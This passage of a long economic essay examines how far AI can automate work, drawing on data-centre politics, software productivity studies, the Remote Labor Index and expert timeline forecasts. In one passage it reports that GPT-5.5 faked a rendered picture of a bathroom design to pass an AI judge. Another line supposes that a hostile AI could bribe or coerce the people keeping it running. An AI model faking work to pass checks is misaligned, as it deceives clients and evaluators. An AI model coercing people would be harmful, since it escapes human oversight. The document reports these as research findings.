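Binder argues that if one US state's regulations keep the robots out, construction "moves next door" and the permissive states get the profits. John Carrington, who runs a company that supplies generators, said much the same about data centres. In Jagran's *नई गवर्नर के सख्त नियमों से पहले SpaceX का बड़ा कदम*, he names Arkansas, Oklahoma and West Virginia as states that would welcome projects if Texas became stricter. Carrington stands to gain from equipment sales in all of these states, but the rush for permits in November does suggest that developers will use any opening they find. Elon Musk responded to Hinojosa's victory by writing that data centres in space looked attractive.

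But local communities are becoming stricter about data centres too. Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres that November, and that all but one succeeded in restraining the industry. A Gallup poll in May found that seven in ten Americans opposed data centres in their own communities. In September, DCD reported that Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, had voted to pause new applications.

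This doesn't refute Binder's argument, which requires only a few willing places, some of which could be in other countries. His argument works best for data centres and factories, which can go almost anywhere with power and a road. It is weaker for copper mines, which have to be where the copper is, and for power lines, which have to cross the land between the plant and its customers. An economy could put all its factories in permissive places and still need a mine or power line on land whose residents refuse to sell.

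### A mediator or a political decision

Some of these conflicts are ordinary work for a mediator. A developer and the families on the nearest road could agree on quieter fans, dimmer lights and a wider strip of trees, much as the two neighbours settled their dispute about the fence. A shortage of human mediators could delay many small projects, and AI that prepared both sides for the talks might help.

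The main questions in Texas, however, were which projects should get scarce grid capacity, who should pay for new power lines, and how much water data centres may use during a drought. The answers affect millions of people who can't all sit down with a mediator, and only a government they accept can sign an agreement for them. So a governor's order, an election and perhaps a new law have driven the outcome. A mediator could help legislators find a compromise, but they would still have to vote on it.

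Mediation would also struggle because the developers have shared so little information. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that most data centre operators in Texas had ignored requests from state agencies to report their water use. Under threat of losing their connection, 95% of projects answered the audit, but as of 3 December only six of more than 400 were willing to make their answers public, according to KEDT. Privacy can help people speak frankly in mediation, but here it is part of the complaint, and Hinojosa wants to stop companies from using confidentiality agreements to hide project details from the public.

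AI could speed up some of the work. The audit had more than 250 questions for each project and over 100,000 answers in total, which a language model could sort and compare in hours. But AI could not bring forward an inauguration or give a new law the consent of voters. If people insist on deciding these matters themselves, the pace of elections and legislatures will limit how fast anyone can build where voters have a say.

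That limit may not last. Binder warns that governments have listened to citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers, and that full automation would remove that need. Texans could slow down data centres in 2026 because a governor wanted their votes. A government that got its revenue from automated factories and its security from drones would have less reason to order an audit or hold an election.

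## What the economic record shows so far

No country has automated most of its work, so economic data can't show directly what would happen if one did. But they can show whether AI is having the early effects that each of the four positions implies. We should state those expected effects before looking at the numbers, because people can explain almost any number afterwards.

| Position | What we should see early on | What would count against it |
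|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research is enough | AI capability speeds up, while output may barely change | AI does nearly all the research, but capability does not speed up |
| Machines must also make chips, energy and robots | Machinery, metals and electricity grow first | Capable robots are cheap, but factories do not multiply |
| Machines must do most of the economy's work | Large gains on single tasks shrink before they reach final output | Total output takes off while people still do much of the work |
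| Some work will stay with people | Some jobs survive even where machines do them well and cheaply | Customers switch as soon as the machines are good enough |

Flat economic growth is therefore no evidence against a software intelligence explosion. The laboratories' figures on their own research are relevant to that question, and sales of humanoid robots are relevant to whether an industrial explosion is under way. Ordinary economic data are most useful for testing whether weak links hold back output, but growth is a poor test even of that for now. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, growth takes about 50 years to rise by half a percentage point, and it often changes by more than that from one year to the next.

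### Why computers earn so little

Computers are the obvious precedent for AI. In a chart by Jones, information technology's share of US value added (the income firms generate from their own activity) stays between about 3% and 4.5% from 1985 onwards. Over the same period, desktop computers and then smartphones came into nearly universal use.

Weak links can explain this. Suppose computing takes 4% of all spending and then becomes 1,000 times cheaper relative to everything else. The ratio of spending on computing to spending on other things changes by a factor of

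1000^(σ − 1),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two.

| σ | Computing's share of spending afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 0.13% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 1.5 | 57% |
| 2 | 98% |

The share did not rise sharply, which is why Jones and Tonetti doubt that computing can easily replace other inputs. But it did not fall sharply either, though their σ of 0.3 implies that it should have. The most likely explanation is that falling prices lowered the share while computers kept taking on new tasks, which raised it. For example, payroll calculations became almost free, and then firms started paying for computers to handle stock control, maps and video calls.

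The flat line is consistent with weak links but doesn't measure them, because a σ of about 1 with no new tasks would produce much the same chart.

The economic record of computers may also be a poor guide to AI. A spreadsheet helps an accountant but can't replace one, so the income that computers could capture was always limited. A technology that replaces labour in general could compete for far more income. Jones starts his simulations with 38.2% of income going to the owners of capital, which leaves about 62% for labour. If AI took over a tenth of all paid work at the same price, it would receive about 6% of national income, twice the current share of computers.

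But competition would probably push its price down. At a tenth of the human price, the same AI would earn only 0.6%, and a chart like Jones's would barely show that AI had taken over a tenth of all work. A small share of spending can mean that a technology matters little or that it has become very cheap. Labour's share of income is a better indicator of general replacement, since it would fall towards zero if machines did everything. But it could stay level for a long time if displaced workers moved to tasks that had become more valuable.

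### From code to finished software

Software is the best place to look for AI's effects because programmers have adopted AI so widely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which over 70% of developers said they use AI daily. Some employers require it, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. If AI is not yet producing much more software, low adoption can't be the main reason.

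In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined public records of each developer's activity with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tool. They matched each developer who started using a tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier. A direct comparison of users with non-users would have been unreliable, because many apparent non-users have AI tools that are missing from the data.

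This creates its own risk, since anything else that changed on GitHub that year could look like an effect of AI. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same comparison on coding tools that don't use AI. They also compared their estimates for autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, with the results of earlier field experiments.

They then tracked the gains through each stage of production. A commit is a saved set of related changes. A pull request is a request for other developers to review changes before they are added to the program, and a release is a packaged version for users. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

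| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 180% rise in commits therefore led to only a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human work that AI has not sped up as much, such as reviewing code and deciding what to build. Their estimates fit an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between one stage's output and the human effort at the next. At that value, if 1% more code at first raises the next stage's output by 0.5%, unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

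The calculation keeps human effort at each later stage fixed, but a developer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing. Releases also range from a spelling fix to a year's work, so if AI lets developers put more into each release, counting releases understates the gain. The data also leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

How much people use software after its release is a better test of its value. Demirer and colleagues tracked new software in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. Releases of new apps have increased since the middle of 2025, sharply at Apple and Chrome, less at Google Play and hardly at all at SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, which they estimated from ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost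 no users.

The extra apps may be bad, or people may not have found them yet. Another possibility is that people have only so many hours to spend on apps. A better calendar app mostly takes users from another calendar app, so the improvement wouldn't show up in total downloads. Books show a similar pattern. Demirer and colleagues cite research finding that language models tripled the number of new titles on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

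### One company's attempt to double its output

He and colleagues studied a medium-sized software company that wanted to show how much AI could do. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity within a year, with no limit on their use of AI. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests (code changes that reviewers accept into the program). The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

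Developers started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues could compare each developer's output before and after, then adjust for the change among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. For example, if a new user went from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those coworkers went from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of AI would be a rise of about 36% (from 22 to 30), not 50%. This estimate is reliable only if both groups' output would otherwise have changed at the same rate. That may not hold, because developers chose when to adopt AI, and an enthusiast might start using it and working harder in the same month.

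By April 2026, the average active developer made 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as before the target. He and colleagues attribute only part of that increase to AI, with a main estimate of 1.46 times. The gain began with a jump of about 12% when a developer started using AI and grew as the developer used it more. Its exact size is uncertain, as other methods put the average effect between about 14% and 42%, and one of the lower estimates could be due to chance.

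Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The benefit was concentrated in newer code. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code collections created since 2022. The estimated increase in older ones was about 12%, which could be due to chance. This matters for the wider economy because many banks, airlines and governments depend on programs written long before 2022.

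The company's financial return from the change is harder to determine. Monthly spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If AI was responsible for a 1.46-fold gain, the April spending bought about 14 extra pull requests per developer, at roughly $61 each. By comparison, an engineer who costs $10,000 a month and makes 21 pull requests costs about $480 per pull request. The extra pull requests look like a bargain if they are worth as much as the old ones, but He and colleagues had no data on what customers would pay for them.

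### What happened to the reviewers

The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Human review was the kind of weak link that should have held output down, but the company got round it by letting AI do much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. By these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

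This is some of the best evidence on whether bottlenecks last, and it supports both sides. Human review slowed the work, since AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to acceptance. But the company could require less human review. An economy can sometimes choose to do without a weak link, which the simple weak-links calculation does not allow for.

Whether that was wise depends on what the reviewers would have caught. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, and neither did quick follow-up fixes. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but a security hole or a tangled design can take years to cause trouble. If it does, engineers will have to spend time fixing it, which will offset some of today's output gain.

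### Whole projects and single tasks

Programmers can use AI for the parts of a job it does well and do the rest themselves. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures something closer to full automation, because AI has to complete an entire freelance project without help. It uses 240 past projects, bought mostly from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. One client wanted an animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and another wanted a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

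Each AI system gets the client's instructions and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best system met this standard on 6 projects (2.5%) when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 38 projects (15.8%) by July 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

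Some of that improvement came from the test conditions. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a limit of $30 of computing per project for the early systems, while Fable 5 could use up to $150. The newer systems also had professional design software and a second AI that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. These are reasonable resources for an AI worker, but they make it hard to tell how much the models themselves improved. The $150 limit is also not far below the $200 that the median client paid.

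AI does far better on single tasks than on whole projects. Mazeika and colleagues cite a test in which models came close to human experts on work such as writing, web searches and administration. Both results can be true because a project can fail on any one of its parts. If a project has ten parts and the client will reject it if any part is bad, a system that gets each part right 83% of the time will complete only about 16% of projects, assuming its mistakes are unrelated. At 93%, it would complete about half. Since a modest gain on tasks can produce a sharp rise in finished projects, the low score is weak evidence that AI will remain unable to complete whole projects.

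The tests also cover different kinds of work. The index includes a lot of design, video and 3D modelling, which current models do worse than writing or coding. Longer projects were no harder for AI than short ones, so METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete may not suit other kinds of work, such as the robotics McCluskey applied it to.

The index could also make AI look more capable of replacing people than it is. It leaves out physical labour and any project that involves dealing directly with a client, so it doesn't measure AI's ability to do care work or mediation. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do all the work of a profession. For example, much of a designer's job is finding out what the client wants, but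 the projects in the index come with that already written down.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on older AI models, but the judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the 6.3% that people passed. In the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 supplied a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake a good picture of the room, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D model. Checking code is different from checking a bathroom design, but the result should still worry the software company that handed most of its reviews to AI.

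### Reading changes in jobs and wages

Employment measures automation only indirectly. Jones points out that radiologists are more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training them. He attributes this to the many things they do besides reading scans, since automating one part of a job can make the rest more valuable. He contrasts them with Uber drivers, whose pay would fall if a machine could do every task in the job.

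Whether a partly automated occupation grows also depends on how much demand for its work rises. Suppose AI lets each radiologist handle four times as many patients. If cheaper scans lead hospitals to order six times as many, they will need 50% more radiologists. If hospitals order only twice as many, they will need only half as many radiologists. The growth since 2016 might simply mean that AI has not yet taken over much of the work.

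OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. That is good for freelancers who get those projects, but the figures can mislead because total freelance work can shrink even while AI-related work grows. OpenAI sells AI and Upwork sells freelancers' time, so both companies benefit if people think the two go well together.

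The same care is necessary with young office workers, whom many people expect AI to affect first. If firms hire fewer of them in occupations that AI can do, the cause could be AI, high interest rates or earlier overhiring. It would help to compare these occupations with ones that react to interest rates in the same way but that AI can't do, such as many construction jobs. If hiring falls equally in both, AI is probably not the main cause. One study found similar gains from AI among junior and senior engineers and the largest gain, about 86%, among managers, many of whom had previously written little code. A firm whose managers can write their own code may need fewer beginners, though the study did not measure hiring.

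AI should affect care work differently from office work. Employment in care should rise if AI makes people richer and they spend more on care, or if it pushes office workers out of their jobs and they compete for work in nursing homes. Pay in care should rise in the first case and fall behind in the second, so wages can help distinguish the two, while a count of carers can't. Prices add little information because wages make up most of the cost of care, so the two will tend to move together.

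Ageing also complicates this, since it raises employment and pay in care even if AI has no effect. Researchers could account for this by comparing regions that are ageing at the same rate but differ in how much of their office work AI can do.

### Lasting bottleneck or early stage

The record so far shows large gains on tasks and small ones in finished output, much as the weak-links view predicts. But the early years of a transformation would look the same. Jones says that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. He and colleagues note that firms' large investments in information technology from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only alongside new skills and reorganised work.

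Even a real gain could be too small to show up in national statistics. Software is only 2% of US GDP, so 30% more of it would raise total output by roughly 0.6%. Spread over the four years since autocomplete tools arrived, that is 0.15 percentage points a year, too little to distinguish from normal fluctuations. Neither slow economic growth nor the software studies are therefore good evidence about whether an acceleration is coming.

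More detailed measurements could distinguish between the two explanations. If the bottleneck is temporary, releases should start to catch up with coding activity as firms reorganise. In Demirer and colleagues' data, autocomplete alone raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, while all the tools together raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%. The newer tools widened the gap, which favours a lasting bottleneck. However, developers have had the most independent agents only since 2025.

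Repeating the Remote Labor Index with the same budget and software each time would show how quickly the models themselves improve. Knowing which projects they keep failing would also help. If each new model completes some projects that the previous one failed, across every kind of work, AI is probably at an early stage. But if scores rise in audio and data analysis while models fail the same architectural projects year after year, something about those projects is hard to automate.

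The most useful figure would be the number of human hours that go into each finished product. Suppose a piece of software used to take 60 hours of coding and 40 of other work, and AI eliminates the coding. If the remaining 40 hours fall only to 38 and then 37 as the models improve, people are still the bottleneck, but if they fall to 25 and then 15, the bottleneck is disappearing. Researchers could also count the hours that go into a year of nursing home care or a settled dispute between neighbours, provided they checked that the residents were well and the neighbours had kept their agreement.

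## When forecasters expect full automation

In the latest survey by AI Impacts, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2042, but gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2098. AI Impacts is a research group that has asked AI researchers about such dates since 2016. Portfolio reports that the group collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The table also includes earlier rounds, and its 2022 and 2023 dates for occupations come from Grace and colleagues.

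| Survey round | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

### Why the two dates should nearly coincide

Because occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Forecasters should even give a slightly earlier date for occupations because, according to AI Impacts, they were asked only when such machines "could be built" for those, which may be before any exist.

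"Every task" ought to include deciding what to do next and noticing when a plan is failing, because both are work. If they were left out, someone could object that a job is more than its tasks.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that different people answered the two questions, so the gap does not mean that any respondent was inconsistent. In 2023 the two groups were much closer on the near future than on the distant one. The group asked about tasks gave a 10% chance of full automation by 2027, and the group asked about occupations gave the same chance by 2037. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how long the delay could be if automation does not come soon. People who think about whole occupations may picture the one that is hardest to automate, which determines the date for all occupations.

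The later dates are also very imprecise. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that each respondent gives only three answers, each pairing a number of years with a probability. Researchers fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. If a respondent puts the chance at 8% within 10 years, 15% within 20 and 30% within 50, two standard curves, the Weibull and the lognormal, both fit closely. The Weibull reaches 50% after about 108 years and the lognormal after about 128, although the respondent gave no estimate beyond 50 years.

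Changes between rounds are more informative than any single date because, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the questions have stayed almost identical. Both dates have moved earlier in every round since 2022. The 2023 round recruited from six journals and conferences instead of two, so part of that year's large shift may come from a change in who answered.

The sample could be biased in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. But Portfolio reports that the latest survey probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the places AI Impacts recruits from. About 10% of those invited replied, and they did so before February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still not clearly above zero.

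### Forecasts that leave out physical work

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asks a regular panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its definition covers only mainly non-physical occupations. In each one, an AI system on sale to the public must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. To meet this definition, AI would presumably have to be able to replace mediators, but not care workers or electricians.

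The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median forecast for when is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting competitions, gave a median of 2047.

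The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. Including it, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. Interpolating between the experts' 2050 and 2065 figures puts that point around 2057.

AI Impacts' respondents expected machines to do every task, including physical ones, by 2042, while the institute's experts expected AI that needs no body to arrive no earlier than 2050, even though that is the easier milestone. The two groups are made up of different people, and getting a panel to agree that AGI exists may take longer than building it, so we can't work out how many years physical work adds by comparing the surveys.

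The difference between the forecasts for two AGI questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, doesn't measure the delay from robotics either, because the questions also differ in other requirements. As originally written, the question on "weakly general" AI needs no robot. The system has to hold a conversation, answer language and maths questions, and learn an old Atari game. The question on the "first general AI system" requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, but the system must also get through a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it, and pass tests of expert knowledge and programming.

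Predicted dates are much earlier for work that is all text. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. But success here means work of "minimally sufficient quality", a much lower standard than doing the work better and more cheaply than a person.

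The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, looks at an even narrower kind of work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "automated coder" as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August the group said its forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier. The reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* includes the group's November update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion in 2027 would be consistent with a forecast that every occupation will be automatable by 2098, if the explosion requires automating only research.

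People's own jobs may affect their forecasts too. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that over half of Anthropic's staff, but only 5% of US workers, think AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030. The staff may know more, or they may believe too readily in what they sell. Both groups could also be right, since programmers work on computers, while a large share of US workers have to lift, drive, cook or repair things. But jobs can't explain the whole difference, because the staff were also more optimistic on a question unrelated to their own work. Among them, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

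### Cotra's and Lee's dates

Cotra sets six milestones by applying her thresholds of adequacy, parity and supremacy to both AI research and AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants. In 2026, she expected AI to reach adequacy in research within a couple of years. She thought parity could follow a couple of years later, and supremacy would then come within another year, around 2031. She thinks AI could by then learn physical skills from far less data than it needs now. Reaching the three production milestones would then mainly require deploying AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to operate.

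Self-sufficient AI corresponds roughly to adequacy in production, because machines would have to keep the whole supply chain going without people. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not by early 2036.

In his debate with Cotra, Lee gave a median of about 50 years for full automation. He put the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance of it never happening at 10% to 20%. Cotra recalled him saying that AI might be intelligent enough to be self-sufficient within ten years but would lack the physical bodies it needed. Physical work therefore adds about five years to Cotra's forecast for AI research, and perhaps forty to Lee's.

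They disagree less about manufacturing than these dates suggest. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. Cotra asked him to imagine production that doubles every year. If it starts at 10,000 robots a year, which is roughly her figure for current output, the total after *n* years is

10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1).

This passes 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth, well within Lee's range. Cotra and Lee disagree about whether the trend has begun. Cotra counts today's humanoids as its start, while Lee is waiting for a robot with a body nearly as capable and durable as a human's.

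Even if it has started, ten years is barely enough time. The same formula gives about 10 million robots by the end of the tenth year. If each worked around the clock and did the work of three people, as Davidson and Hadshar assume, they could replace about 30 million workers. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently keep AI running. The robots could just about replace them, but only if every robot worked in the AI supply chain, none wore out and the supply chain didn't grow. If each robot lasted one year, about half of them would have worn out by then.

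Cotra, however, suggests that very intelligent AI might direct laboratory work that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves, which would make millions of humanoid robots unnecessary. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks such machines could take decades to develop.

### What would change their minds

Both would watch how many humanoid robots companies build and how well the robots work, and Lee would look especially at repair costs. Cotra said her dates for the robot route would move later if general-purpose robotics made no progress over the next couple of years. She also wants to know why robot hands are poor. If somebody could build an excellent hand for $100 million, the remaining problem would be price, which tends to fall with experience, but the delay might be much longer if nobody could build one at any price.

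Robot counts can mislead if shortages of a few parts later limit production, so *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) also considers how long factories take to build and how many components suppliers can make.

Cotra prefers to count the people that AI still needs, from mines to chip factories. Her forecast implies that this number should fall sharply within a few years. The number also matters for safety, because a hostile AI that needed only a thousand people might be able to bribe or coerce them, which would be much harder with ten million.

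Cotra and Lee would draw opposite conclusions from a likely development, such as a chip factory installing specialised robots and cutting its staff from 1,000 to 50. Cotra would see automation taking over more of the supply chain. Lee would see what he expected, since he thinks companies will automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire someone for the rest. He would be more impressed by humanoid robots that could take over a growing share of all jobs, which he thinks could lead to complete automation after a decade or so. The factory's staffing over the next few years would help settle the disagreement. A fall from 50 to 10 and then to one would support Cotra's view, while a staff that stayed near 50 as output multiplied would support Lee's.

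Her second route makes her forecast harder to test. Slow progress in robotics would count against the humanoid route, but it wouldn't rule out a sudden discovery by a very intelligent AI. Lee's forecast is also hard to test, because a median of 50 years is compatible with almost any result this decade.

### The record of past forecasts

Forecasters have recently underestimated how well AI would do on computer-based tests. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, with more than seven months of the year left.

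Long-range forecasts have a worse record, and their errors have been in predicting dates that were too early. Good suggested 1978 for his ultraintelligent machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. So the recent surprises are a reason to expect rapid progress on benchmarks, but they don't show that forecasts of full automation are too late.

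Lee once wrote that Starship's delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere, and he cites that mistake as evidence that physical machines can take longer to spread than expected. Self-driving cars also took far longer to become a service than their early performance suggested. These are only two cases, and Lee picked them to illustrate delay. But robots did most of the household chores in Holson's forecast much sooner than he expected.

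Whether success comes quickly or slowly may depend more on the kind of test than on whether the work is physical. Holson needed a single video of success, and success on a benchmark is measured by a score. Starship and Waymo had to work reliably every day, at a price customers would pay. The same contrast appears in office work. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic job tasks, shortly after the benchmark's release, but Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* notes that the economic effects have remained muted.

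The record on benchmarks is therefore most relevant to AI Impacts' questions, which are about what is feasible. Lee's examples are more relevant to self-sufficient AI, which would require machines to be running the mines and power plants already. Even there, sidewalk delivery robots may be too pessimistic a guide, because chip makers have much more to gain from automation than a food delivery company does.
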